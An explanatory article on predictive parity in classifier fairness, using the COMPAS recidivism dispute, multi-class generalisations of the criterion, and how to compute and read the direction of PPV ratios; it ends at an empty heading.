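# Overall predictive parity: comparing positive predictive values across groups, and how the criterion relates to equalised odds and calibration

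## What predictive parity compares, and the dispute that made it known

Predictive parity is a fairness test for classifiers, the programs and scoring rules that sort people into classes such as "will repay" and "will default". A classifier passes if the same share of its positive predictions come true in every group. If a bank's model marks some applicants as good borrowers and 70 per cent of the men it marks repay, predictive parity requires that about 70 per cent of the women it marks repay too. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value (PPV), and machine learning researchers usually call it precision.

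Predictive parity is one of many group fairness tests, which compare averages between groups of people, for instance by race, sex or age. A classifier can pass one of these tests and fail another on the same data. Predictive parity became widely known in 2016 through such a case, a public dispute over a risk score used in American criminal courts. The counts from that dispute also help explain the basic rates.

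### One table and the rates it yields

The score is Northpointe's COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* and cover only the white defendants. A score of 5 or more counts as "higher risk", which is the positive prediction. A new arrest within two years counts as reoffending, which is the positive outcome.

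| White defendants | Did not reoffend | Reoffended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled low risk | 1,139 | 461 | 1,600 |
| Labelled higher risk | 349 | 505 | 854 |
| Total | 1,488 | 966 | 2,454 |

A "positive" outcome can be good or bad. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) point out in *Fairness Metrics* that the positive class may be the students who pass a test or the parolees who commit a new crime.

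Two of the rates use the row totals. Of the 854 people with the higher-risk label, 505 reoffended, so the PPV is 59.1 per cent. Of the 1,600 people with the low-risk label, 1,139 did not reoffend, so the negative predictive value (NPV) is 71.2 per cent.

The true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) use the column totals as denominators. Of the 966 people who reoffended, 505 had the higher-risk label, so the TPR is 52.3 per cent and the false negative rate is the remaining 47.7 per cent. Of the 1,488 people who did not reoffend, 349 had the higher-risk label, so the FPR is 23.5 per cent. The base rate is the share of the whole group that reoffended, 966 of 2,454 or 39.4 per cent. It describes the people and their records, so changing the labels would not change it.

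Much of the confusion in this subject comes from the denominators. PPV divides by the number of people the classifier labelled positive. TPR divides by the number whose true outcome was positive, and FPR by the number whose true outcome was negative, whatever label they received. The 349 white defendants who received the higher-risk label and did not reoffend are 40.9 per cent of everyone with that label, but only 23.5 per cent of everyone who did not reoffend. In ordinary English, either percentage could be called "the share of false alarms".

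### Three families of group criteria

Most tests of group fairness fall into one of three families. Independence requires each prediction to be equally common in every group, regardless of the true outcomes. Separation requires each prediction to be equally common in every group among people with the same true outcome. Sufficiency requires each true outcome to be equally common in every group among people with the same prediction.

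Demographic parity, which compares how often each group receives each prediction, is the familiar form of independence. With two classes, separation is equalised odds, meaning equal TPR and equal FPR. Predictive parity belongs with sufficiency, and Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) also place it there in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*. Equal PPV is only part of sufficiency, because a two-class classifier must also have equal NPV to satisfy it.

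In an invented example from Garg and colleagues, a lender's model fails all three criteria. The model assesses 60 people in an orange group and 40 in a blue group. It predicts repayment for 36 of the orange group (60 per cent) and 12 of the blue group (30 per cent), so independence fails. Among the people who would repay, it correctly predicts repayment for 28 of 40 in the orange group and 8 of 20 in the blue group. Among those who would default, it wrongly predicts repayment for 8 of 20 in the orange group and 4 of 20 in the blue group. (The paper's text swaps these last two rates between the groups, but its table of counts matches the figures here.) Both rates differ between the groups, so separation fails. When the model predicts repayment, it is right for 28 of 36 people in the orange group (78 per cent) and 8 of 12 in the blue group (67 per cent), so predictive parity fails too.

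COMPAS gave a more awkward result, because the answer depended on the family.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that COMPAS, Northpointe's risk score, was biased against Black defendants. Judges in Broward County received the scores when they decided whom to release before trial, and judges in several states saw such scores at sentencing. Race was not among the 137 questions behind the scores, but the reporters found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had received the higher-risk label almost twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. They also found that, among those who did reoffend, white defendants had received the low-risk label far more often than Black defendants.

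Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique, arguing mainly that the score was equally predictive for both groups. A higher-risk label, it said, meant about the same chance of reoffending whether the defendant was Black or white. ProPublica did not deny this, and in its reply that July it repeated its finding that about 60 per cent of the people rated higher risk went on to commit new crimes, whatever their race.

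ProPublica's counts contain the evidence for both positions.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 (51.4%) | 966 of 2,454 (39.4%) |
| Labelled higher risk | 2,174 of 3,696 (58.8%) | 854 of 2,454 (34.8%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| PPV | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |
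| NPV | 990 of 1,522 (65.0%) | 1,139 of 1,600 (71.2%) |

(*Machine Bias* prints the first false positive rate as 44.9 per cent, a rounding difference.)

The two false positive rates differ by 21 percentage points and the two PPVs by 4. ProPublica relied on the error rates and Northpointe on the predictive values, and both calculated correctly. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier with equal PPVs must differ between groups in its false positive rate, its false negative rate or both. Chouldechova (2017) formalised this connection in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. She called Northpointe's test predictive parity and ProPublica's test error rate balance, her name for equalised odds, and traced the gap in error rates to the difference in base rates, 51 against 39 per cent. Grazioso and colleagues and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also describe both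 sides as right about their own figures.

The two sides had different people in mind when they argued about which figure should matter. Northpointe argued that the error rates were of no practical use to criminal justice staff, who see a label and have to judge what it implies. ProPublica took the position of a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the risk of being wrongly labelled. Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician whom ProPublica consulted, said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

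*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, an academic rejoinder in a journal of the US federal courts, was harsher on ProPublica. It concluded that the report relied on faulty statistics and had failed to show any racial bias in COMPAS. That conclusion goes too far if it means that the gap in error rates was not real. The counts show the gap, and Chouldechova found it at every cut-off she examined.

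Northpointe objected to ProPublica's cut-off, arguing that merging the medium scores (5 to 7) with the high ones (8 to 10) inflated the false positives. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that, according to the company's user guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. It also reran the comparison with only the high scores as positive. The disparity grew, and Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled high risk.

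### Where the denominators went wrong

Each side accused the other of misreading the rates, and anyone who checks fairness reports can learn from some of the misreadings.

The table in *Machine Bias* had a row headed "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", with 23.5 per cent for white and 44.9 per cent for Black defendants. These are shares of the people who did not reoffend, but a reader could easily take them as shares of the people labelled higher risk. If the row had given the share of higher-risk labels that proved wrong, the figure would have been higher for white defendants (40.9 per cent) than for Black defendants (37.0 per cent). Northpointe complained of this mix-up, saying that ProPublica had presented "model errors" as if they were "target population errors", Northpointe's term for the complement of the predictive values. ProPublica replied that it had reported true and false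 positive rates. That was correct of its calculations, but its July article mistakenly described the 45 and 23 per cent as shares of the defendants rated higher risk.

A second mistake concerns the likelihood ratio, which is TPR divided by FPR. ProPublica calculated 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own table, the PPV was 59 per cent for white defendants and 63 per cent for Black defendants. The ratio measures how much a label changes the odds of reoffending, and white defendants had lower odds to begin with. Whether the likelihood ratios are equal therefore does not determine whether predictive parity holds.

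### How nearly equal the predictive values were

COMPAS was only approximately "equally predictive" from the start. Chouldechova judged that it satisfies predictive parity at high enough cut-offs, including the one ProPublica used. Using ProPublica's data, *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) later reported a statistically significant difference in PPV between Black and white defendants. Several Black subgroups were consistent with parity, and the departures were concentrated among younger Black men, whose PPV was higher than that of white defendants. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), which also used ProPublica's data, finds the same pattern among Black men under 25 and among younger men of all races taken together. PPV can therefore be similar across two large groups but differ clearly among the subgroups within them.

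The low-risk label fits Northpointe's claim less well than the higher-risk label does. Its NPV was 65.0 per cent for Black defendants and 71.2 per cent for white defendants, a wider gap than the one in PPV. The difference by sex was larger still. ProPublica estimated that 47.5 per cent of women with a high score reoffended within two years, against 61.2 per cent of men. COMPAS therefore fails predictive parity between women and men, and a judge who read a high score as equally serious for both would have overestimated the risk from women.

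The data were also flawed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the newsroom's two-year file included people scored after 1 April 2014 only if they had reoffended, although that was too late for two full years of follow-up. The file therefore had 998 reoffenders too many, and removing them lowers the overall two-year base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent.

The denominator of the FPR includes only people who did not reoffend, so the correction does not change it, and Barenstein found that the false negative rate hardly changed either. Removing the surplus reoffenders lowered PPV and raised NPV, both substantially, so the 63 and 59 per cent in the table are probably both too high. The correction therefore barely affects the error rates ProPublica cited, but the predictive values Northpointe cited need recalculating for each group before anyone relies on them.

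### What an auditor has to settle

Someone who must decide whether a classifier meets predictive parity meets the problems of the COMPAS case again, roughly in this order:

1. Which predictions must be equally reliable across groups: the positive label alone, or every label the classifier can give?
2. Which group's predictive value goes in the denominator of the ratio, and does a result above 1 mean that the other group is better or worse off?
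3. Do the data contain enough people, with outcomes recorded in the same way for each group, to distinguish a real gap from chance or from a faulty sample?
4. Do the base rates differ, and if so, how far must the classifier depart from equalised odds or demographic parity in order to have equal predictive values?
5. If the labels come from a score, does good calibration of that score (a match between scores and observed frequencies) ensure equal predictive values at the chosen cut-off?
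6. Given what a label does to the person who receives it, and how well the recorded outcome reflects the truth, is predictive parity the right thing to ask for?
7. If the classifier falls short, what changes would bring it into line, and who would bear the cost?

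## Defining overall predictive parity for two classes and for many

The name "predictive parity" refers to at least two different conditions when a classifier has two labels, and even more are possible when it has three or more. Two auditors can check the same predictions for "predictive parity" and reach opposite conclusions, so readers need the formula as well as the name.

In the formulas below, Y is a person's true class, Ŷ is the predicted class and G is the group. The expression P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) is the share of people in group a predicted to be in class 1 who truly belong to it. In a two-class problem with 1 as the positive label, this share is the group's PPV.

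### One label or both

Chouldechova's predictive parity concerns the positive label only:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

Garg and colleagues use the same definition. Real data almost never produce exact equality, so an auditor also needs a tolerance. Chouldechova considers PPVs that lie within a small amount δ of each other, and Grazioso and colleagues describe a threshold ε, the largest acceptable gap.

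A stricter condition comes from a law journal. In the article *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) treated the two labels of a rearrest forecast separately. Groups have parity in positive predictive value if forecasts of rearrest are right equally often, and parity in negative predictive value if forecasts of no rearrest are right equally often. If both hold, Mayson calls the result "overall predictive parity". It adds a second equation to Chouldechova's:

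P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 0, G = a) = P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 0, G = b)

The statistician Richard Berk and colleagues had already named the same pair of equations "conditional use accuracy equality". Mayson also gives "calibration within groups" as a synonym, but calibration is a condition on numerical scores, and Garg and colleagues define it separately.

With two classes, demographic parity needs only one equation. If a lender approves 30 per cent of each group, it must reject 70 per cent of each group, because approvals and rejections are shares of the same people. PPV is a share of the people predicted positive and NPV is a share of those predicted negative, so groups can have equal PPVs but different NPVs.

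Mayson's own example has this pattern. An algorithm assesses ten grey figures and ten black ones. It forecasts rearrest for four grey figures, two of them correctly, and for two black figures, one of them correctly. The PPV is 50 per cent in both groups, so Chouldechova's condition holds. But the forecast of no rearrest is right for five of six grey figures (83 per cent) and seven of eight black ones (88 per cent), so overall predictive parity fails.

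COMPAS also looks worse under the stricter definition. Mayson says in a footnote that its predictions were right equally often for each race in both the low-risk and high-risk categories. But in ProPublica's counts, the higher-risk label was right more often for Black defendants, and the low-risk label was right more often for white defendants. The gap was wider for the low-risk label (NPV) than for the higher-risk label (PPV).

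The loan example of Garg and colleagues also has gaps in opposite directions. Predictions of repayment are more reliable for the orange group (78 per cent correct, against 67 per cent for the blue group), while predictions of default are more reliable for the blue group (16 of 28 correct, or 57 per cent, against 12 of 24, or 50 per cent, for the orange group). A lender who published only the PPVs would leave out the second gap.

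Several papers use "predictive parity" for the strict condition that both PPV and NPV are equal across groups. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) defines it as requiring that the probability of the true behaviour, given any decision, be the same for every group. With two possible decisions, this means equal PPV and equal NPV. The paper summarises the idea as "similar individuals who are awarded similarly should be similarly deserving". *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) also includes both predictive values. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) has the clearest vocabulary, with a separate name for each equation, and requires each to hold for every pair of groups.

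| Condition across groups | Names in use |
|---|---|
| Equal PPV | Predictive parity (Chouldechova; Garg and colleagues); positive predictive parity (*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*) |
| Equal NPV | Negative predictive parity (*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*) |
| Equal PPV and equal NPV | Overall predictive parity (Mayson); conditional use accuracy equality (Berk and colleagues); predictive parity (*Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*; *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*; *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness*) |

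### From two classes to many

Many decisions have more than two outcomes: a hospital sorts patients into routine, urgent and emergency cases, and a lender sorts applicants into credit tiers. Grazioso and colleagues proposed a version of predictive parity for such problems. It treats every label as Chouldechova treats the positive one:

P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, G = a) = P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, G = b), for every class k and every pair of groups a and b

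With two classes, k takes the values 1 and 0. Setting k = 1 gives equal PPV, and setting k = 0 gives equal NPV. Grazioso and colleagues note that requiring both is stronger than the usual two-class definition, so their formula does not generalise that definition. The formula instead generalises Mayson's overall predictive parity, and the term can be used for any number of classes to mean equal predictive values across groups for every label.

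No multi-class formula seems to go by Mayson's exact name. Grazioso and colleagues call theirs "multi-class predictive parity" and say that, to their knowledge, earlier work covered sufficiency only for two classes. A table of multi-class metrics in *Learning Optimal Fair Scoring Systems for Multi-Class Classification* (Rouzot, Ferry and Huguet, 2022) is consistent with this. It lists statistical parity, which does not involve the true class, and four metrics that compare people who share a true class or who all fall outside a particular one. None of the five compares people with the same prediction.

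Putzel and Lee's *Blackbox Post-Processing for Multiclass Fairness* (2022) equalises a "false detection rate", or FDR, for each class. As Rouzot and colleagues write out the condition, it concerns how often people who do not belong to class k receive the label k. This is a false positive rate, so equalising it is a form of equalised odds. The abbreviation can mislead because elsewhere FDR usually stands for the false discovery rate, which is 1 minus PPV, and equalising that for every class would be overall predictive parity.

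The appendix example headed as multi-class predictive parity in the paper by Grazioso and colleagues is misleading. It repeats an earlier example about credit tiers, and its formula compares people with the same true class rather than the same predicted class. The definition in the main text is the one to implement.

The class-by-class condition also assumes that the model predicts every label for at least one person in each group. If the model never predicts "premium" for one group, that group has no predictive value for "premium", and the equation for that label is undefined.

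An auditor may not want to require all K equations. Rouzot and colleagues suggest applying fairness conditions only to "sensitive labels", the outcomes with a great impact on people's lives. They developed the idea for other metrics, but it works for predictive values too. A hospital might require equal predictive values for "routine" and "emergency" and tolerate differences for "urgent". Its report should list the chosen labels, because the criterion is no longer overall predictive parity.

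### Which wrong class people belong to

Overall predictive parity fixes how often each label is right. It does not fix what happens when the label is wrong, and for more than two classes that leaves a gap between it and full sufficiency, which requires

P(Y = j | Ŷ = k, G = a) = P(Y = j | Ŷ = k, G = b), for every true class j and every predicted class k

Suppose a triage model labels 100 patients in each of two groups "routine", and 80 in each group are routine cases. The other 20 are urgent cases in the first group and emergencies in the second. The "routine" label passes the class-by-class test, since it is right 80 per cent of the time in both groups. Sufficiency still fails, because the mix of true classes among patients labelled "routine" differs between the groups. A nurse who relies on the label will make the same number of mistakes in each group, but the mistakes in the second group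 are far more dangerous.

Counting the equations shows why this cannot happen with two classes. Among people with a given label, the shares who belong to each true class add up to 1, so K − 1 of them determine the last one. For a pair of groups, sufficiency therefore imposes K − 1 equations for each of the K labels, or K(K − 1) in all, while overall predictive parity imposes K. With two classes both numbers are 2, and the conditions coincide. With three classes sufficiency imposes six equations and overall predictive parity three, and with ten classes the numbers are 90 and 10.

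Grazioso and colleagues acknowledge that their formula ignores which classes the mislabelled cases actually belong to. They argue that people who act on predictions mostly need them to be correct. That is reasonable when all mistakes under a label are about equally harmful, as they might be when a shop sorts customers into marketing segments. In triage, some mistakes are more harmful than others, so an auditor should compare the share of every true class under each label across groups.

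### Summed precision and pooled precision

Both of the remaining definitions reduce each group to a single number before comparing groups. Purificato, Boratto and De Luca (2024), in *Toward a Responsible Fairness Analysis*, generalised several two-class fairness metrics and tried them on four datasets, using two neural network models that infer users' characteristics from their behaviour. Purificato (2025), in *Fairness Analysis of Graph Neural Networks for Behavioral User Modeling*, gives the motive: two-class metrics oversimplify by forcing attributes with many values into two categories. One of the generalised metrics, as Grazioso and colleagues write it out, adds up a group's precision over all classes and requires equal totals:

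Σₖ P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, G = a) = Σₖ P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, G = b)

The total can be as high as K, so it is not a probability. Dividing it by K gives the plain average of the class precisions, which machine learning researchers call macro-averaged precision. The metric's name, "overall accuracy equality", can be confusing because Berk and colleagues had already used it to mean that each group has the same overall share of correct predictions.

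Pooled precision, also called micro-averaged precision, divides the total number of correct predictions across all classes by the total number of predictions. When each person gets exactly one label, this equals ordinary accuracy, so it isn't a separate measure of overall predictive value.

The proof takes three steps. Let n(k, j) be the number of people in a group with predicted class k and true class j, and let N be the size of the group. Then

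pooled precision = Σₖ n(k, k) / Σₖ Σⱼ n(k, j)

1. The denominator adds the people with label 1, the people with label 2 and so on. Each person has exactly one label, so it counts everyone once and equals N.
2. The numerator counts the people whose predicted class is their true class.
3. The quotient is therefore the number of correct predictions divided by N, which is the group's accuracy.

Pooled recall, the same calculation with people sorted by true class, has the same numerator and a denominator that also adds up to N, so it too equals accuracy. Equal pooled precision is therefore the same condition as equal pooled recall, which might seem to test separation, so it cannot be evidence of sufficiency in particular. The proof requires that each person receives exactly one label. If a model can assign several labels or none, as a system that tags documents by topic does, the denominator counts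 labels instead of people, and pooled precision and accuracy can differ.

Grazioso and colleagues give a small example of what equal accuracy permits. Two men and two women apply for loans, and one man and one woman would repay. A model approves both men and rejects both women. Its accuracy and pooled precision are both 50 per cent for each sex, but the PPV for women is undefined because the model gives no woman the positive label.

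### A three-class example

In this invented case, a model assigns 100 people in each of two groups to three classes.

| | Predicted class 1 | Predicted class 2 | Predicted class 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: correct / predicted | 32 / 40 | 28 / 40 | 12 / 20 | 72 / 100 |
| Group B: correct / predicted | 12 / 20 | 28 / 40 | 32 / 40 | 72 / 100 |
| Precision, group A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
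| Precision, group B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Ratio, B to A | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

Pooled precision is 0.72 in both groups. The summed precisions are 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1 for group A and 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.1 for group B. Both tests therefore show perfect parity, even though a prediction of class 1 is right for 80 per cent of group A and only 60 per cent of group B. The figures are reversed for class 3. If class 1 means "approve" and class 3 means "refuse", someone who assumed the labels were equally reliable in both groups would place too much trust in group B's approvals and group A's refusals.

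Comparing the sum of class precisions across groups can miss a disparity, because a shortfall on one label can cancel a surplus on another. Equal sums are still necessary for overall predictive parity. If each class's precision is the same across groups, the sums must be the same too, so unequal sums prove that overall predictive parity fails.

Pooled precision lacks even that property, because it weights each class by how often the model predicts it. Suppose the classes had precisions of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 in both groups, so that overall predictive parity held exactly, and the numbers of predictions stayed as in the table. Group A would still have a pooled precision of 0.72, but group B's would be 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.68. An auditor using pooled precision would report a disparity even though each predicted label is equally reliable in both groups.

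Cancelling also happens in real data. In ProPublica's counts for COMPAS, the average of PPV and NPV is 64.0 per cent for Black defendants and 65.2 per cent for white defendants. These averages differ by about 1 percentage point, although PPV differs by about 4 points and NPV by about 6.

A single figure can keep positive and negative gaps from cancelling by combining their absolute values. Grazioso and colleagues take the largest absolute gap over all classes and pairs of groups, which is 0.20 in the example. Holistic AI's *Multi-Class Classification*, the documentation of a fairness software library, describes a multi-class version of statistical parity that averages the absolute differences between two groups over the classes, then takes either the mean or the maximum of the resulting distances. Applied to precision, this method gives (0.20 + 0 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.13, even on the "maximum"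 setting, because the maximum is taken after the averaging. A report that gives "the maximum disparity" should therefore specify what the maximum is taken over.

### Testing one class against the rest

Most published fairness metrics assume two classes, so an auditor with a three-class model may split the problem into three two-class problems, each comparing one class with the rest. Grazioso and colleagues tested this one-versus-rest method in experiments and concluded that it usually makes disparities look smaller than they are, in some cases by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

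The researchers used two public datasets. Adult holds census records of 48,842 people and is normally used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. To get three classes, they split the lower earners into two groups by level of education, then removed the education fields from the model's inputs because these would have revealed which group a lower earner belonged to. The second dataset covers university students, of whom 32 per cent dropped out, 18 per cent were still enrolled and 50 per cent graduated.

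On each dataset they trained random forests, models that combine many decision trees, with ten-fold cross-validation. This method divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn a model trained on the other nine. The researchers calculated a fairness score in each fold and averaged the ten scores, following three procedures:

- In the native procedure, they trained a three-class model and took, in each fold, the largest gap in precision over all classes and pairs of groups.
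- In the relabelling procedure, they kept the three-class model's predictions, renamed one class "positive" and the other two "negative", and measured the gap in PPV.
- In the retraining procedure, they renamed the classes first and trained a new two-class model for each.

The most striking result came from the student data, which had four groups defined by gender and international status. The native score for predictive parity was 0.633. Relabelling gave 0.375 for dropout, 0.528 for enrolled and 0.328 for graduate, and retraining gave 0.235, 0.350 and 0.467. Grazioso and colleagues attribute such lower scores to merging distinct classes, which they think masks disparities between groups.

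That explanation cannot account for the relabelled figures for predictive parity. After relabelling for class k, the people with a positive prediction are exactly those with predicted class k, and the correct predictions are those for people who truly belong to k. Merging the other two classes therefore leaves the PPV unchanged.

The difference must therefore come from how the procedures combine the gaps. Relabelling follows one class through all ten folds and averages its gaps. The native procedure picks the worst class afresh in each fold and then averages. A made-up case with two classes and two folds shows the effect:

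| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap for class 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Gap for class 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Larger gap in the fold | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The same predictions give one-versus-rest scores of 0.25 and 0.25 and a native score of 0.40. The native score averages the largest gap in each fold, while each one-versus-rest score averages a single class's gap across folds, so the native score is always at least as high as the highest one-versus-rest score. The two are equal only if the same class has the largest gap in every fold.

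The published scores fit this account. In the table, the classes for the Adult dataset are lower income with less education, lower income with more education, and higher income, and those for the student dataset are dropout, enrolled and graduate.

| Data and groups | Native | Class 1 relabelled | Class 2 relabelled | Class 3 relabelled | Native minus highest relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
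| Adult, sex | 0.0650 | 0.0375 | 0.0462 | 0.0388 | 0.0188 |
| Adult, race | 0.0671 | 0.0487 | 0.0338 | 0.0325 | 0.0184 |
| Adult, sex and race | 0.1596 | 0.0927 | 0.0956 | 0.1338 | 0.0258 |
| Students, gender | 0.1445 | 0.0487 | 0.1073 | 0.0855 | 0.0372 |
| Students, international status | 0.4162 | 0.1870 | 0.3091 | 0.1225 | 0.1071 |
| Students, gender and international status | 0.6331 | 0.3753 | 0.5281 | 0.3276 | 0.1050 |

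In the last row, 0.105 of the native score comes from taking the maximum within each fold before averaging. The rest of the shortfall for dropout (0.153) and graduate (0.200) arises because those classes have smaller average gaps than "enrolled". If the software treats groups with no predictions the same way in both procedures, these two effects account for the whole difference between the native and relabelled scores.

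A supplementary experiment almost completely isolates the effect of the maximum. The researchers added synthetic students to the training data to balance the groups and classes, but left the test data unchanged. For the four groups by gender and international status, the relabelled scores were nearly identical, at 0.393, 0.396 and 0.397. The native score was 0.634, even though no class was noticeably worse than the others on average.

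The excess tends to be larger where groups are small, probably because of chance. International men make up 0.68 per cent of the students, so even a file of 10,000 students would put only about seven of them in each test fold, divided among three predicted classes. A precision calculated from two or three people can vary widely, with values such as 0, 0.5 and 1, and a procedure that picks the largest gap in each fold will tend to pick gaps caused by this variation. The score of 0.633 is therefore a poor estimate of how much less reliable the labels are for any particular group.

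Unlike relabelling, retraining produces a new model that makes new predictions. Its effect on PPV is the difference between the retrained and relabelled scores for the same class. In the student data with four groups, retraining lowered the gap by 0.140 for dropout and 0.178 for enrolled but raised it by 0.139 for graduate, so it did not consistently reduce disparities.

The largest shortfall that Grazioso and colleagues report for predictive parity, 0.398, can be split in the same way. It is the difference between the native score (0.633) and the retrained dropout model's score (0.235). Retraining accounts for 0.140 of it, choosing dropout instead of enrolled for 0.153, and taking the maximum within folds for 0.105.

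Their criticism of one-versus-rest testing is stronger for other criteria. If a model predicts "enrolled" for a student who graduates, the prediction is wrong, but it counts as correct in a test of dropout against the rest. Relabelling therefore changes accuracy. In the Adult data, the accuracy gap between the sexes was 0.037 with three classes and 0.125 after relabelling as higher income against the rest. Relabelling also merges error rates that equalised odds would compare separately, and removes the information about wrong classes that full sufficiency requires.

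They are also right that an auditor who tests a single class can miss the class with the largest gap. A university would probably look at dropout first, but the relabelled gap in PPV between male and female students was 0.049 for dropout and 0.107 for "enrolled".

Testing every class therefore solves the problem for predictive parity on finished predictions. An auditor can pool the held-out predictions from all ten folds into one table per group and calculate each class's precision once. The largest one-versus-rest gap then equals the native multi-class gap, and the tables also show which label and groups produce it.

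## Computing the ratio and reading its direction

For each label, an auditor computes the ratio by dividing one group's predictive value by another's. The ratio is harder to interpret than to compute, because the same number can mean that a group is better or worse off depending on the label, and some popular ways of summarising it don't show which group has the higher value.

### From two predictive values to one ratio

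The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the label, and write it in words ("high risk", "grant the loan") instead of as 1 or 0.
2. Choose the reference group, whose predictive value goes in the denominator.
3. Divide the compared group's PPV by the reference group's PPV. The result is R.
4. Summarise. With one label and two groups, R is already the summary. With more labels or groups there are several values of R, and the auditor needs a rule for combining them.

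A high COMPAS score has a PPV of 47.5 per cent for women and 61.2 per cent for men. With men as the reference group, R is 47.5 / 61.2 = 0.78. With women as the reference group, it is 1.29. Both ratios describe the same gap, so if a report gives only one without naming the reference group, readers cannot tell for which sex a high score was more often wrong.

Overall predictive parity requires a ratio for each label. By race, with white defendants as the reference group, the COMPAS counts give R = 1.06 for the higher-risk label and R = 0.91 for the low-risk label. The two ratios can differ much more. Fairo's *Predictive Parity*, the documentation of a fairness toolkit, describes a function that returns one ratio for PPV and another for NPV. In its sample output, the PPV ratio is exactly 1.0 but the NPV ratio is 4.17 (NPVs of about 0.83 and 0.20), so an auditor who checked only the PPV ratio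 would report perfect parity.

Conventions for the reference group differ. In the *fairmodels* package (Wiśniewski and Biecek, 2021), the user names the subgroup suspected of being the most privileged. Other definitions use the majority group or the group with the highest value. Choosing the group with the highest value suits rates at which people receive something good, because that group is then the best off. It suits PPV less well, since a high PPV is not always good for the people it describes.

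### The label decides what the direction means

If the label is "grant the loan" and R is below 1, borrowers in the compared group repaid less often. Auditors commonly read this as a sign that the lender applied an easier standard to that group, accepting some of its members at a higher risk of default. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) also calls predictive parity an "outcome test", which fits this practice of judging a standard by the outcomes of the people accepted. PPV alone cannot show whether the standard was easier, and a loan that ends in default may not have benefited the borrower, but the reading is common enough that a report should anticipate it.

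Now suppose the label is "high risk" and R is again below 1. A larger share of the compared group's flagged members would not have reoffended, and the same reasoning suggests that the group faces a harsher standard.

| Label | R below 1 | R above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable ("grant the loan") | The compared group's accepted members repay less often; usual reading: an easier standard for the compared group | The compared group's accepted members repay more often; usual reading: a harder standard for the compared group |
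| Unfavourable ("high risk") | The compared group's flags are wrong more often; usual reading: a harder standard for the compared group | The reference group's flags are wrong more often; usual reading: a harder standard for the reference group |

Ratios on opposite sides of 1 can therefore support the same conclusion. In COMPAS, R is above 1 for the higher-risk label and below 1 for the low-risk label, because Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants under both labels. On the usual reading, both ratios suggest a slightly easier standard for Black defendants, the opposite of what ProPublica concluded from the error rates.

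How to interpret R depends on how the label is coded. In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) trained four models on data from the US National Institute of Justice, with "will not reoffend" as the positive prediction. That prediction was correct more often for white people than for Black people, by 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points depending on the model. With white people as the reference group, R is therefore below 1 for a favourable label. Joshi concluded that the models were unfair to white people, who apparently had to be less likely to reoffend to receive the favourable prediction.

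But the paper later reports the same four gaps as gaps in PPV for the opposite label, "will reoffend". If the figures are for that label, R below 1 means that the models' flags were wrong more often for Black people, and the unfairness is in the opposite direction. Readers can't tell from the numbers alone which label is correct.

Goodman-Meza, Martinello and colleagues (2026) make a similar slip with demographic parity, a related measure. In *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, they used a language model to read the discharge summaries of 859 patients at a Sydney hospital. They reported demographic parity figures of 0.579 for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients and 0.883 for non-Indigenous patients, and took these to mean that the model gave the positive label to the Indigenous group less often. The other columns of their table imply the reverse.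 The model labelled 32 of the 76 Indigenous patients (42 per cent) as people who inject drugs, against 91 of the 779 non-Indigenous patients (12 per cent). The published figures are the shares who received the negative label.

The slip changed the size of the disparity as well as its direction. Dividing the lower share by the higher gives 0.66 for the negative label and 0.28 for the positive one, so the ratio for one label cannot be used in place of the ratio for its opposite.

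### Reverse discrimination

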